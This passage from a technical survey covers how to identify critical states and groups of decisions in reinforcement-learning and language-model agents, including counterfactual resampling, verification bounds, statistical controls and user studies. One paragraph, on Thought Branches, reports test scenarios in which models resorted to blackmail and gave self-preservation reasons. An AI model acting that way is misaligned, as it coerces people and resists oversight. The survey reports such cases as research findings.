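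2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic bound reaches the required probability of safety, and as unsafe if its optimistic bound falls short of it.
3. Stop if the two bounds nearly agree everywhere.
4. Otherwise, query the policy in the highest-ranked states.
5. Delete from the model every action the policy did not choose in those states.

Each round can only raise the pessimistic bounds and lower the optimistic ones, and the two are equal once every decision is fixed, so the procedure must end. A "safe" verdict is a proof, because it holds even if the policy chooses the worst action in every untested state. This worst case corresponds to the adversary in the game-theoretic definitions of importance, except that the policy's own choices are fixed in the tested states. The decisions fixed in those states are therefore a strictly sufficient group for safety, although the procedure doesn't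 look for the smallest such group. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

The corridor shows how repeating the ranking can uncover a joint effect. Suppose safety means never hitting a wall, and that in each state the agent either makes the trained policy's move or goes straight on. Going straight on at A, B or D makes the agent hit a wall, so these states have rank 1. C has rank 0 because an agent that misses the turn there can still get out at D. If the policy turns correctly at A, B and D, querying it at these three states is enough to prove that the whole corridor is safe, and {A, B, D} is one of the smallest sufficient groups.

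Suppose the policy wrongly goes straight on at D. Once the procedure builds that decision into the model, missing the turn at C becomes fatal, so C's rank rises from 0 to 1 and the next round tests it. C matters because the policy fails at D, although the two states look different and neither ranking alone shows the connection. Pranger and colleagues describe the same effect in larger environments, where the tests spread backwards from a danger to the states that lead to it.

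They tried the method on a small grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The grid has 49 cells and the agent can face four ways, which makes 196 states. After 33 queries, the method had classified 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. When they chose the states to query at random, they had to query almost all of them. The unsafe states include any from which no policy could rule out falling into the lava, so not all of them reflect mistakes by the agent.

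In a drone task with 25,517 states, the method separated the two cases. At the two highest noise levels, it found 15 and 775 states from which the policy was unsafe even though safe behaviour was possible. At the lowest noise level, ranking the states cut the total time from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

### Testing a fraction of each cluster

Testing every important state takes a lot of computation in large environments, so Pranger and colleagues add an optional step that groups similar states. They take the states above a certain rank, cluster them with k-means by their description and importance, and test only a random fraction of each cluster. Each test runs the agent from one state for a limited number of steps. The whole cluster counts as unsafe if any tested state leads to a violation, and as safe otherwise.

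They applied this to a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, each described by the skier's position, tilt and speed. They clustered states with a rank above 0.8 and tested 20% of each cluster. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Larger clusters gave a smaller reduction, because one failure marked more states as unsafe and the procedure then had to run more tests around the larger unsafe region. Total running time fell less than the number of tests, from 127 minutes to an average of 86, because computing the bounds also takes time.

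Testing only some of the states in a cluster no longer proves that the rest are safe. A failed test still reveals a real violation, at least in the simulator, but a safe verdict for an untested state now depends on the assumption that the policy acts alike in similar states. If a cluster of 25 contains one unsafe state, testing five states misses it 80% of the time. If it contains three, the tests miss all of them about half the time. The procedure then treats the cluster as safe when it computes the bounds for other states, so one wrong verdict can produce more. The procedure can also label 24 safe states unsafe because of a single unsafe state in their cluster.

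Pranger and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. The method can still be used without clusters when a proof is essential. The version with clusters is better seen as an efficient way to search for failures.

### From clusters to joint effects

The best argument for grouping states by similarity is practical, because a person can understand "states in which the agent digs the tunnel" far more easily than an unlabelled list of the states with the largest coefficients in one of Levin and Chockler's components. Having few clusters also makes it feasible to test every combination. ASAP used between 5 and 11 clusters per task, which gives between 32 and 2,048 ways to choose which clusters to mutate. With 50 runs for each, at the speed Pouget and colleagues reached in MiniGrid, testing all 2,048 would take about ten hours. An experimenter could then calculate Shapley values and interaction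 indices for the clusters that are exact except for noise in the measured returns.

Testing every combination of clusters can still miss a necessary group that combines part of one cluster with states from another. If we cluster the corridor's states by their open sides, A and D are always mutated together, and the agent gets out exactly when {A, D} and B are normal. C then appears to have no effect in any of the 32 combinations, because whenever D is mutated, the agent has already failed at A.

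Splitting the clusters that matter would solve the problem in this example. {A, D} clearly matters, so the experimenter would divide it into A and D and test again, and the new combinations would show that C and D can replace each other. Baier and colleagues also split important blocks in their algorithm for exact responsibility values. Splitting can still fail if the cluster that needs it appears not to matter, for instance because one of its decisions helps and another does equal harm.

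## Resampling the steps of language-model agents

When the agent is a language model, its state is all the text so far: its instructions, its earlier messages and everything its tools have returned. Changing one word changes the state, so states almost never recur across runs. Nobody can therefore build the table of states that Pouget and colleagues score, or the matrix of states and runs that PCA needs. Researchers instead return to a step in a finished run, have the model choose again and let the run continue from there.

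### Drawing a step again

Resampling replaces the fixed default action with another draw from the model itself, so the new action is always one the agent might have taken. But resampling can only measure the effect of a decision if the agent's action varies between draws. The corridor agent makes the same move every time, so resampling would give all six states an effect of 0, even A and B. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, warns that an effect of zero at such a step is "the absence of a measurement" and not evidence that the step lacks influence.

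Resampling a step usually means resampling every later step too. If the experimenter compares the new runs with the single recorded run, an irrelevant early step can seem important because the decisive later step is also resampled. In an artificial chain of four steps, Mahale shows that an irrelevant first step and the decisive second step get exactly the same score. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a simple control. The experimenter replays the agent's original action at the same step, resamples the later steps, and subtracts the resulting success rate from the success rate of the runs in which that action was resampled.

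The experimenter also has to restore everything outside the text, such as files and databases. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. Runs restored from exact snapshots diverged from the original in 9 of 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence, and saving it removed every divergence.

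### Critical steps of search agents

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, a training method first posted in December 2025, measured how much single steps matter to agents that answer factual questions by searching and reading documents. They define the criticality of a state as

$$
C(s_t)=\operatorname{std}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\bigl[R(\tau_{s_t,a'})\bigr],
$$

the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent redraws its action at $s_t$ and then always picks the likeliest next word. Fixing the later choices in this way removes most of the chance that enters after the redrawn step.

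Redrawing the action had almost no effect on the reward in over half of 294 states from 70 tasks. In about 10%, the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4. If the reward is 0 or 1, the agent succeeds in those states with between 20% and 80% of its possible actions. Choosing search terms or a page to open mattered more than summarising a page or giving the answer, and the first few steps tended to matter more than later ones.

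Criticality alone cannot distinguish between several possible causes of the low scores. The agent may draw equivalent actions every time, it may fail the question whatever it does, or a later step may make up for a bad one, as D does for C in the corridor.

Measuring the criticality of every state would take too much computation during training, so Shen and colleagues use the agent's uncertainty instead, which they estimate from how improbable its own sampled actions are. The agent was clearly more uncertain in highly critical states. The difference implies that, given one random state of high criticality and one of low criticality, the agent is more uncertain in the first about 71% of the time. The measure can still mislead, since an agent may only be uncertain between two wordings of the same search.

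CARL samples extra actions in uncertain states and trains only on actions for which it has sampled an alternative. The usual method, GRPO, gives every step of a run the same credit. The table compares the two methods on a 4-billion-parameter model limited to 10 actions per question. F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct answer.

| Training method | Average F1 | Actions trained on, per question |
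|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 | 80.9 |
| CARL | 58.4 | 32.0 |
| CARL, extra actions in random states | 56.2 | 30.1 |
| CARL, training on all actions | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| CARL, same reward for the whole run | 52.9 | 45.5 |

With up to 32 actions per question, CARL's lead grew to 1.8 points and it trained on 72% fewer actions, although it generated about a fifth more. The choice of states clearly contributes, because choosing them at random lowers the score by 2.2 points. Leaving out the non-critical steps adds only 0.9 points, so its main benefit is that training takes less compute.

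Tasks that need a long chain of correct steps may call for the opposite approach, spreading credit over every step. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained customer-service agents on tasks that take five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer, the order and the replacement product before making an exchange. Spreading credit evenly gave a test score of 0.563. Concentrating it on the steps with visible progress gave 0.510, no better than concentrating it on random steps. The lookups are necessary, but they don't change the database, so the progress measure gave them no credit. These results are compatible with CARL's, because the experiment covers a single training update and its concentrated credit went almost entirely to one step, a far narrower selection than CARL's. But resampling will also give a vital lookup a score near zero if the agent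 always performs it correctly.

### Classes of similar contexts

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, get round the lack of recurring states by defining a critical state as a class of similar contexts, such as "the tool the user needs is not yet available". The class does the job of an abstract state, but people propose it from the structure of the task. It must come with a local score $z$, which grades the step soon after it happens, and must meet three conditions:

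- **Action-sufficiency:** once the context and $z$ are known, the action gives no further information about the final return.
- **Headroom:** some action has a clearly higher average $z$ than the actions of a reference policy.
- **Trainability:** the actions the current policy draws differ in their average $z$.

Varying rewards do not establish the third condition. In one set of runs, the agent correctly declined to act every time, yet the reward swung between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. Chen and colleagues therefore draw several actions in the same context and several continuations of each action. This lets them split the variance of the score:

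$$
\operatorname{Var}(z\mid x)=\operatorname{Var}_a\bigl(\mathbb E[z\mid x,a]\bigr)+\mathbb E_a\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(z\mid x,a)\bigr].
$$

The first part comes from the choice of action and the second from later chance. With few continuations, the action averages also vary by chance, so the method subtracts an estimate of this chance variation. The correction is important because even if every action succeeded half the time, averages over four continuations would have a variance of 0.0625, more than any of the corrected values in the table below.

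The main test used two kinds of task in which the agent first lacks something, either a tool or a detail of the request, and receives it one turn later. Chen and colleagues measured the variance for the responses before and after that point, using eight actions and four continuations each, and then trained each response separately:

| Task | Response trained | Variance due to the action | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
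|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | after | 0.0267 | +14.3 |
| Missing tool | before | 0.0103 | −4.5 |
| Missing detail | before | 0.0361 | +3.8 |
| Missing detail | after | 0.0000 | +1.0 |

In both tasks, the response with the higher variance gained more from training. The result for the missing tool is strong, but for the missing detail, the difference of 2.8 points is fewer than six of the 200 test items. Guessing would also pick the better response in both tasks a quarter of the time, since each task had only two to choose from. Which response is better to train also depends on the model. With a different model, Chen and colleagues trained the response *before* the tool arrived and gained 4.4 points.

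An agent in the missing-tool task must first wait and then make the right call, so the two responses are an obvious pair to test jointly, but Chen and colleagues score and train them one at a time.

### Sentences that steer a chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence of this chain of thought can count as a step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 such chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a model solving ten difficult mathematics problems. They define the counterfactual importance of a sentence $S_i$ in three steps:

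1. Continue the reasoning 100 times from just after $S_i$, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place.
2. Compare the final answers in the two sets by their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. Keep only those replacements $T_i$ that differ in meaning from $S_i$.

In symbols,

$$
\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\Vert\,p(A)\bigr],
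$$

where $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a replacement.

The filter is needed because a model often restates the same idea. Suppose the answer is right 90% of the time with the original idea and 10% without it, and 80 of 100 replacements restate it. The unfiltered success rate is then 74%, so removing the sentence appears to lower the rate by 16 percentage points, although removing the idea lowers it by 80. Bogdan and colleagues use a second network to turn sentences into vectors, and they count two sentences as different in meaning if their similarity is below the median.

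Sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step scored highest, and calculations scored lower. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older way of measuring importance, which forces the model to answer at once, misses this sentence because the model has not yet done the calculations that follow from it.

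### Links between steps

Bogdan and colleagues also measure how one sentence affects another. They take the probability that a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when $S_i$ is present, and subtract the probability that it appears after a different $T_i$. The difference includes indirect effects through the sentences in between. To isolate direct effects, they block the model from attending to one sentence and measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. The two measures correlate modestly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

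In the base-16 problem, blocking revealed a chain from the decision to recheck the answer of 20, through the discovery that it conflicted with 19, to the explanation of the mistake. But one step can lead to another that does not matter, as A leads to F in the corridor. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with sentences that have several independent sufficient causes, where steps can replace each other.

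Mahale separates direct and indirect effects on the *outcome* by resampling one step while keeping later actions as recorded. In the artificial chain, half of the decisive step's effect was direct and half went through the final tool call. In about one run in ten, the direct and indirect effects cancelled exactly.

### Redrawing several steps together

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses one kind of replacement, in which a model that loses an idea at one sentence may state the same idea later. It resamples repeatedly until the idea is absent from the rest of the reasoning, and only then measures the effect on the outcome. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision. Plans had more influence. The method changes several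 positions at once, but it groups them in advance by similarity of meaning, so it cannot discover that two different ideas matter together.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) comes closest to testing arbitrary groups. The method holds a set $S$ of steps at their recorded actions, redraws all the others, and defines $v(S)$ as the resulting probability of failure. It then estimates Shapley values from random orders of the steps. In one test on an artificial model, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing either step alone therefore lowers the probability of failure by 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4, which exceeds the total of 0.91. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each step.

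The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes these values as a way to detect redundancy and synergy, but the interaction index is needed to tell them apart. The index would be +0.49 in Shah's test, where failure requires both mistakes, and −0.49 if either mistake alone were enough. It can be calculated from the values $v(S)$ that Shah's method already estimates. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers.

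Other work considers steps one at a time, even where it allows for joint causes. *DCFA* (2026) recognises that some failures cannot be repaired by any single correction, but still names one decisive step, the one whose correction most reduces the failure. If either of two mistakes is enough to ruin a run, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes two tests for each reasoning step, deleting only that step and keeping only that step. Both tests would miss C and D in the corridor.

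Failures caused by several steps together may be common. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs by changing one step. The rest may include runs with several mistakes, but also runs where none of the three corrections tried at each step was good enough. In three of the four sets of tasks, a model predicted the outcome of the repair instead of running it.

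No published study appears to have resampled chosen combinations of steps in real language-model agents and identified the groups that matter. One reason is the computation required, since a chain of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and running 100 continuations for each would take over a million. Even the effect of a single step is hard to measure. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) ran 27,520 continuations to score 172 steps of a household-task agent twice. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.736, but their rankings correlated at only 0.330, and just 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Estimating an interaction between two steps requires four success rates instead of two, so the estimate would be noisier still.

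The other obstacle is that redrawing an early step changes the context for the later steps. If the agent looks up a different order, keeping "refund the first order" as its next action may make no sense. In Mahale's chain, once the decisive step was changed, the policy would have chosen the recorded final action only one time in ten.

Grouping contexts into classes could ease both problems. An experimenter could resample the agent's response whenever a context from a chosen class comes up, whatever its exact text. Macar and colleagues have already sorted sentences by meaning into 32 clusters for each of several job applications and averaged each cluster's effect over many chains of thought. With so few classes, each would recur often enough for random mutated sets, and experimenters could then apply the group-finding methods developed for game-playing agents to the results.

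## How a group is tested and what people learn from it

An experimenter can check any proposed group with new runs, whichever method produced it. They can keep only the group's decisions, mutate only the group, compare the group's joint effect with the sum of its members' individual effects, or compare the group with random groups. Levin and Chockler run only the first check, which doesn't show whether each state's effect depends on the other states in the group.

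### The checks applied to the corridor

In the table below, the joint loss is the fall in return when all the states in the group, and no others, are mutated. The last column is the sum of the losses from mutating each member alone. All the corridor figures in this section are new calculations, with "go straight on" as the default action.

| Group | Return, only the group normal | Return, only the group mutated | Joint loss | Sum of single losses |
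|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {C, D} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {C, D, E} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {E, F} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

{C, D} passes the necessity test but fails the sufficiency test. A group can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the agent starts just west of C, heading east. {C} is sufficient because the agent gets out when only C is kept, but it isn't necessary because the agent still gets out at D when only C is mutated.

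Only the last two columns separate {C, D}, whose members back each other up, from {A, B}, whose members are each necessary. They don't show that E is a passenger in {C, D, E}. To find passengers, the experimenter can mutate the whole group and then restore one member at a time. Restoring C or D gets the agent out, but restoring E does not. This test fails for {A, B} because the agent still misses one turn when the other is restored, so both look like passengers.

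Comparing a group's loss with the losses of random groups can miss states that act together. Of the corridor's 15 pairs of states, ten bring the return to 0 when mutated, nine of them because they contain A or B. The tenth is {C, D}, whose loss looks ordinary beside the others. But it is the only pair whose joint loss exceeds the sum of the losses from mutating each state alone. An experimenter looking for states that act together should therefore compare this excess, rather than the loss itself, with the excess in random groups.

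In large groups the excess is hard to measure, because the sum of single losses uses the same baseline return once for every member and so multiplies any error in it. With a group of 50 states, 50 runs per test and a success rate near 90% in every test, the standard error of the excess is about 2.1, twice the largest possible loss. Splitting the group into two random halves and comparing the joint loss with the sum of the losses from mutating each half takes fewer runs and lowers the standard error to about 0.08. A pair of partners lands in different halves about half the time, so five random splits will separate a given pair at least once about 97% of the time.

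### A worked design with two random controls

*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) gives a good example of a controlled test. The agent refines its internal representation of the current state up to eight times before it acts, and learns when to stop. Salla and Stepputtis tested whether the trained agent relies on the extra computation in the states where it computes longest.

They let the agent play, recorded the number of refinements for each decision, and found the cutoff for the top quarter. They then ran the agent again and limited every decision at or above that cutoff to one refinement. The default action is therefore the one the agent itself picks after a single refinement, which is a much milder change than a random action. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen decisions, averaging over ten random draws for each of five separately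 trained agents.

Over the nine tasks in which this agent had beaten one with a fixed number of refinements, cutting the longest decisions lowered the reward by 0.0894 on average, and cutting random ones lowered it by 0.0430. Part of the gap arises because long decisions have more computation to lose. In PickCube, where a robot arm picks up a cube, the targeted cut removed 4.80 refinements per decision and the random cut 2.47. Salla and Stepputtis therefore added a second control, which cuts random decisions until the total amount of removed computation is the same:

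| Task | Loss, longest decisions | Loss, equal number of random decisions | Loss, equal computation removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.106 | 0.039 | 0.084 |
| StackCube (stacking cubes) | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| AntMaze (walking robot in a maze) | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| Moving two cubes to set positions | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.212 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.089 | 0.043 | 0.078 |

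The average gap shrank from 0.046 to 0.012, so about three quarters of the apparent effect came from how much computation the test removed rather than where it was removed. The targeted loss was still larger by 0.0065 to 0.0219 in seven of the twelve tasks. In four others the two losses were within 0.004 of each other, and in the remaining task the agent never used more than one refinement.

The second control is biased in the opposite direction. The targeted cut in PickCube covers 35% of decisions. To remove as much computation at random, the control has to cut about 68% of all decisions, including about two thirds of the long ones. This overlap with the targeted cut makes the two losses more similar. Drawing the control only from decisions outside the targeted cut would avoid the overlap, but in PickCube those decisions contain less than half the computation that the targeted cut removes.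 The same problem arises when a group of states covers most of a run, because the remaining states have too few visits for a control of equal size.

Salla and Stepputtis did not compare the joint loss with single losses, but their PickCube figures allow a rough check. Cutting one decision short caused an average loss of 0.061 while the arm was grasping, 0.047 while it was lifting, 0.069 while it was steadying the cube and 0.004 during the approach. About 35 of the roughly 100 decisions in a run were long. Their single losses, estimated from the phase averages, add up to about 1.75, while the joint loss was 0.106. The two measures may be on different scales, but a gap this wide suggests that the losses overlap heavily, as they do at A and B. The long decisions matter as a set, and there is no sign that one makes up for the loss of another.

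The random control must account for how often the agent visits each state when the units are groups of states, but not in this design, where every unit is a single decision. For groups, the experimenter can sort states into bands by number of visits and replace each member of the group with a random state from the same band. Ten such random groups are enough to estimate an average but too few to show that a group is unusual, because an ordinary group would rank above all ten by chance one time in eleven. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 random groups.

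### When an override changes the route

Salla and Stepputtis warn that after its first altered action, the agent may visit different states from those it meets in normal play, which is a distribution shift. Their comparison therefore includes later effects as well as the quality of the altered decisions.

The shift can put the agent in an unfamiliar state, where it may act badly for reasons unrelated to the group. An early override can also prevent later ones. If the experimenter mutates A and B together, the run ends at A, before the override at B. Visit counts change too. The original agent never reaches D, so a frequency-matched control for {C, D} has to use counts from mutated runs.

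As a remedy, Salla and Stepputtis suggest, but did not try, shuffling the recorded numbers of refinements among a fixed set of saved states and letting the same policy continue from each one. This keeps the total computation and the tested states the same and changes only how many refinements each state gets. But holding the states fixed removes too much for finding groups, since C and D form a group because missing the turn at C takes the agent to D. It makes more sense to let the route change and report by how much, for example as the number of overridden steps per run and the share of steps in states that never occur in normal play.

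Mutated runs take the policy into unfamiliar parts of the environment, and Pouget and colleagues see this as an advantage because it shows how the policy behaves there. This is useful for studying rare situations, but anyone who wants to know which decisions earn the reward in ordinary play should give these states less weight.

### Other defaults, other abstractions, other agents

Pouget and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when the default changes from "repeat the previous action" to a random action. This is fair for the claim that SBFL needs fewer restored states than a random ranking, but the share of states that had to be restored changed a lot. In Chopper Command, the agent needed 23% of states restored to regain half the return with one default and 83% with the other, and in Road Runner it no longer regained half at all. Their summary table understates some of the change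 because, for the Atari games, its column on steps needed to regain half the return repeats the column on states. For Assault, it lists a change of 8 points, while the full results show a rise from 57% of steps to 85%.

A group that passes its tests under two different defaults is much better supported than one tested under a single default. The experimenter can also check the abstraction by splitting any abstract state in the group that merges many screens and mutating each part separately. If only one part matters, the group's description is too broad.

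How broadly a state is described also affects comparisons with events that people consider critical. In PickCube, Salla and Stepputtis marked the steps next to a contact, grasp, lift or recovery as critical. These steps made up 23% of all decisions and 49% of the long ones. When they instead counted the whole of the grasping, lifting and steadying phases, critical steps made up 44% of all decisions and 81% of the long ones. Under both definitions, long decisions fell on critical steps about twice as often as expected by chance.

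The result also depends on the threshold. Maliha and Hougen report that overriding the steps chosen by their masks cut the reward in Connect 4 by 16.2% with a threshold of 0.5, but by 12.9% with 0.4 and 12.1% with 0.6. If those figures are right (several others in their paper look wrong), changing the threshold by 0.1 makes almost as much difference as the 4.6-point lead they report over StateMask.

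A repeatability test has to cover both fresh samples from the same agent and newly trained agents. For the same agent, one can extract groups from two independent samples and count the states they share. Two random groups of 50 out of 5,000 states share half a state on average, so even ten shared states would be far above chance. A small overlap is harder to interpret because two different groups, such as {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, can be equally correct, so it is safer to also test the group from one sample in fresh runs.

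A retrained agent may take another route and never meet the listed states. A rule for choosing states can carry over, though not always. Salla and Stepputtis could apply the rule "the quarter of decisions with the most computation" separately to each of their five agents per task. But the detector that learned critical video frames from one Pong agent did worse than random selection on other Pong agents.

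Results can also depend on the choice of tasks. Salla and Stepputtis measured the correlation between how much the targeted cut exceeded the equal-number control and how much the agent gained over a fixed number of refinements. It was 0.87 across seven of their tasks but −0.26 across all twelve.

### Ways of showing a group

For small mazes, a heat map works well. Pouget and colleagues divide each square of a MiniGrid maze by the four directions the agent can face and colour each part from blue for unimportant to red for important. They also show runs of the original policy and a pruned policy side by side in the same maze, with the default steps in blue. Atari games have no such map, so people usually see example frames or short clips.

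The best-known method for choosing clips is HIGHLIGHTS, which *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) credits to Amir and Amir (2018). According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), the algorithm scores each state the agent visits by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values there. It keeps a fixed number of top-scoring states and the steps around each one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps only the higher-scoring of the two, so that the clips don't all show the same situation.

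That gap is the measure that failed to distinguish turns from straight stretches in the corridor, so the clips show moments where the agent *could* fail badly. The clips are also shown separately, with no sign that any two belong together, and the variant will tend to drop one of two partners that look alike.

Explaining {C, D} would require showing what happens under different overrides. In one clip the agent misses the turn at C and gets out at D, and in another it misses both and hits the wall. None of the user studies below tested such clips.

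### What people did with critical states

Neither Pouget and colleagues nor Levin and Chockler ran a user study, although both teams acknowledge that claims about explanation need one. The closest evidence comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), in which Huang, Bhatia and colleagues showed people states where the best action was worth much more than the average one.

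In the main study by Huang and colleagues, 60 people judged two policies for steering a simulated car on a highway. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one also failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted them into ten clusters by the network's internal activity, and picked the most critical state from each cluster. One third of the participants saw these ten states for each policy, another third saw the policy acting in random states, and the rest watched a minute of ordinary driving. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take over the wheel in new situations.

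People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). People in the other two conditions showed no significant difference. Trust ratings showed the same trend, but it was not significant. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take over in general, even from the worse policy. Some of that added trust was probably misplaced, since the test situations included two that the worse policy could not handle.

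An earlier experiment by the same team, with 72 people and the game Pong, used hand-assembled sets of critical states. Participants lost trust sharply when one of the states showed the agent making a wrong move, but they did not lose significant trust when a critical state was missing from the set. This suggests that people may not notice when a group is incomplete. Even among participants who saw only correct behaviour, almost half chose to take over in one critical situation that the agent could handle.

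These studies are good evidence that well-chosen states can be more informative than random ones. But Huang and colleagues scored each state separately and clustered similar states only to avoid repetition, so the studies don't test groups.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) comes closer to studying joint decisions. It showed 20 people summaries of how several agents share out tasks. They answered questions about the agents' coordination better with the new summaries than with a baseline. They rated the summaries after learning how many questions they had got right, which may have influenced the ratings.

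*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) showed participants a summary of some states and asked them to predict the agent's actions in states outside the summary, which measures understanding more directly than a rating does. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removed the lives, points and remaining moves from its five-second clips so that viewers had to judge the agent by its behaviour.

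### Ranked lists in the hands of programmers

Pouget and colleagues have no user study, so they point to research on whether SBFL helps programmers find bugs. The two main studies seem to disagree. Levin and Chockler make the related argument that isolating the most important decisions leaves fewer places to look for a problem.

In the main experiment of *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011), 24 graduate students each debugged two programs, Tetris and a library called NanoXML. They used a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for one program and ordinary tools for the other. The list made no significant difference to the average time for either program. Among the ten strongest students, those with the list fixed Tetris in 8:51 minutes and those without it took 14:28, a significant difference. But Parnin and Orso classed students as strongest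 if they had completed both tasks, and the list may have affected who did.

Another ten students worked with either the original ranking or an altered one. Moving the Tetris fault from position 7 down to 35 did not slow them significantly, and moving the NanoXML fault from position 83 up to 16 did not speed them up. With five students in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The usage records are more informative. Students jumped around in the list instead of reading from the top. Of ten who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped there, and the others kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average, apparently because they could not tell from the statement what was wrong with it.

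Five years later, Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, tested 36 professional programmers on 16 real bugs from four larger projects. Fixing a bug took an average of 11 minutes with an accurate list, 16 with a mediocre one and 26 with none, and both lists gave a significant improvement. Xia and colleagues constructed the lists themselves rather than using SBFL. Each list had only ten statements and always included the fault, placed at random in the top five positions for the accurate list and in positions 6 to 10 for the mediocre one. The other nine were random statements from the same execution.

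The two results are compatible. A short list that is certain to contain the fault saves time, but a real ranking may put the fault in position 83, and people may not recognise it when they reach it. Pouget and colleagues are encouraged by the finding that even mediocre tools help, but a "mediocre" tool in that finding still places the fault in the top ten. Their own rankings cover far more than ten states. A programmer can read a statement and follow the code around it, whereas a typical entry in their ranking for an Atari game is a blurry grey picture of 18 × 14 pixels.

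Groups might help with the lack of context that Parnin and Orso observed, because each state would be shown with the others that make it important. To test this, researchers could show some participants a group that has passed the tests above and others a random group of the same size and visiting frequency. Both sets of participants would then predict whether the agent still succeeds when it takes the default action in particular member states, alone or together. Their predictions are easy to check by running the agent.
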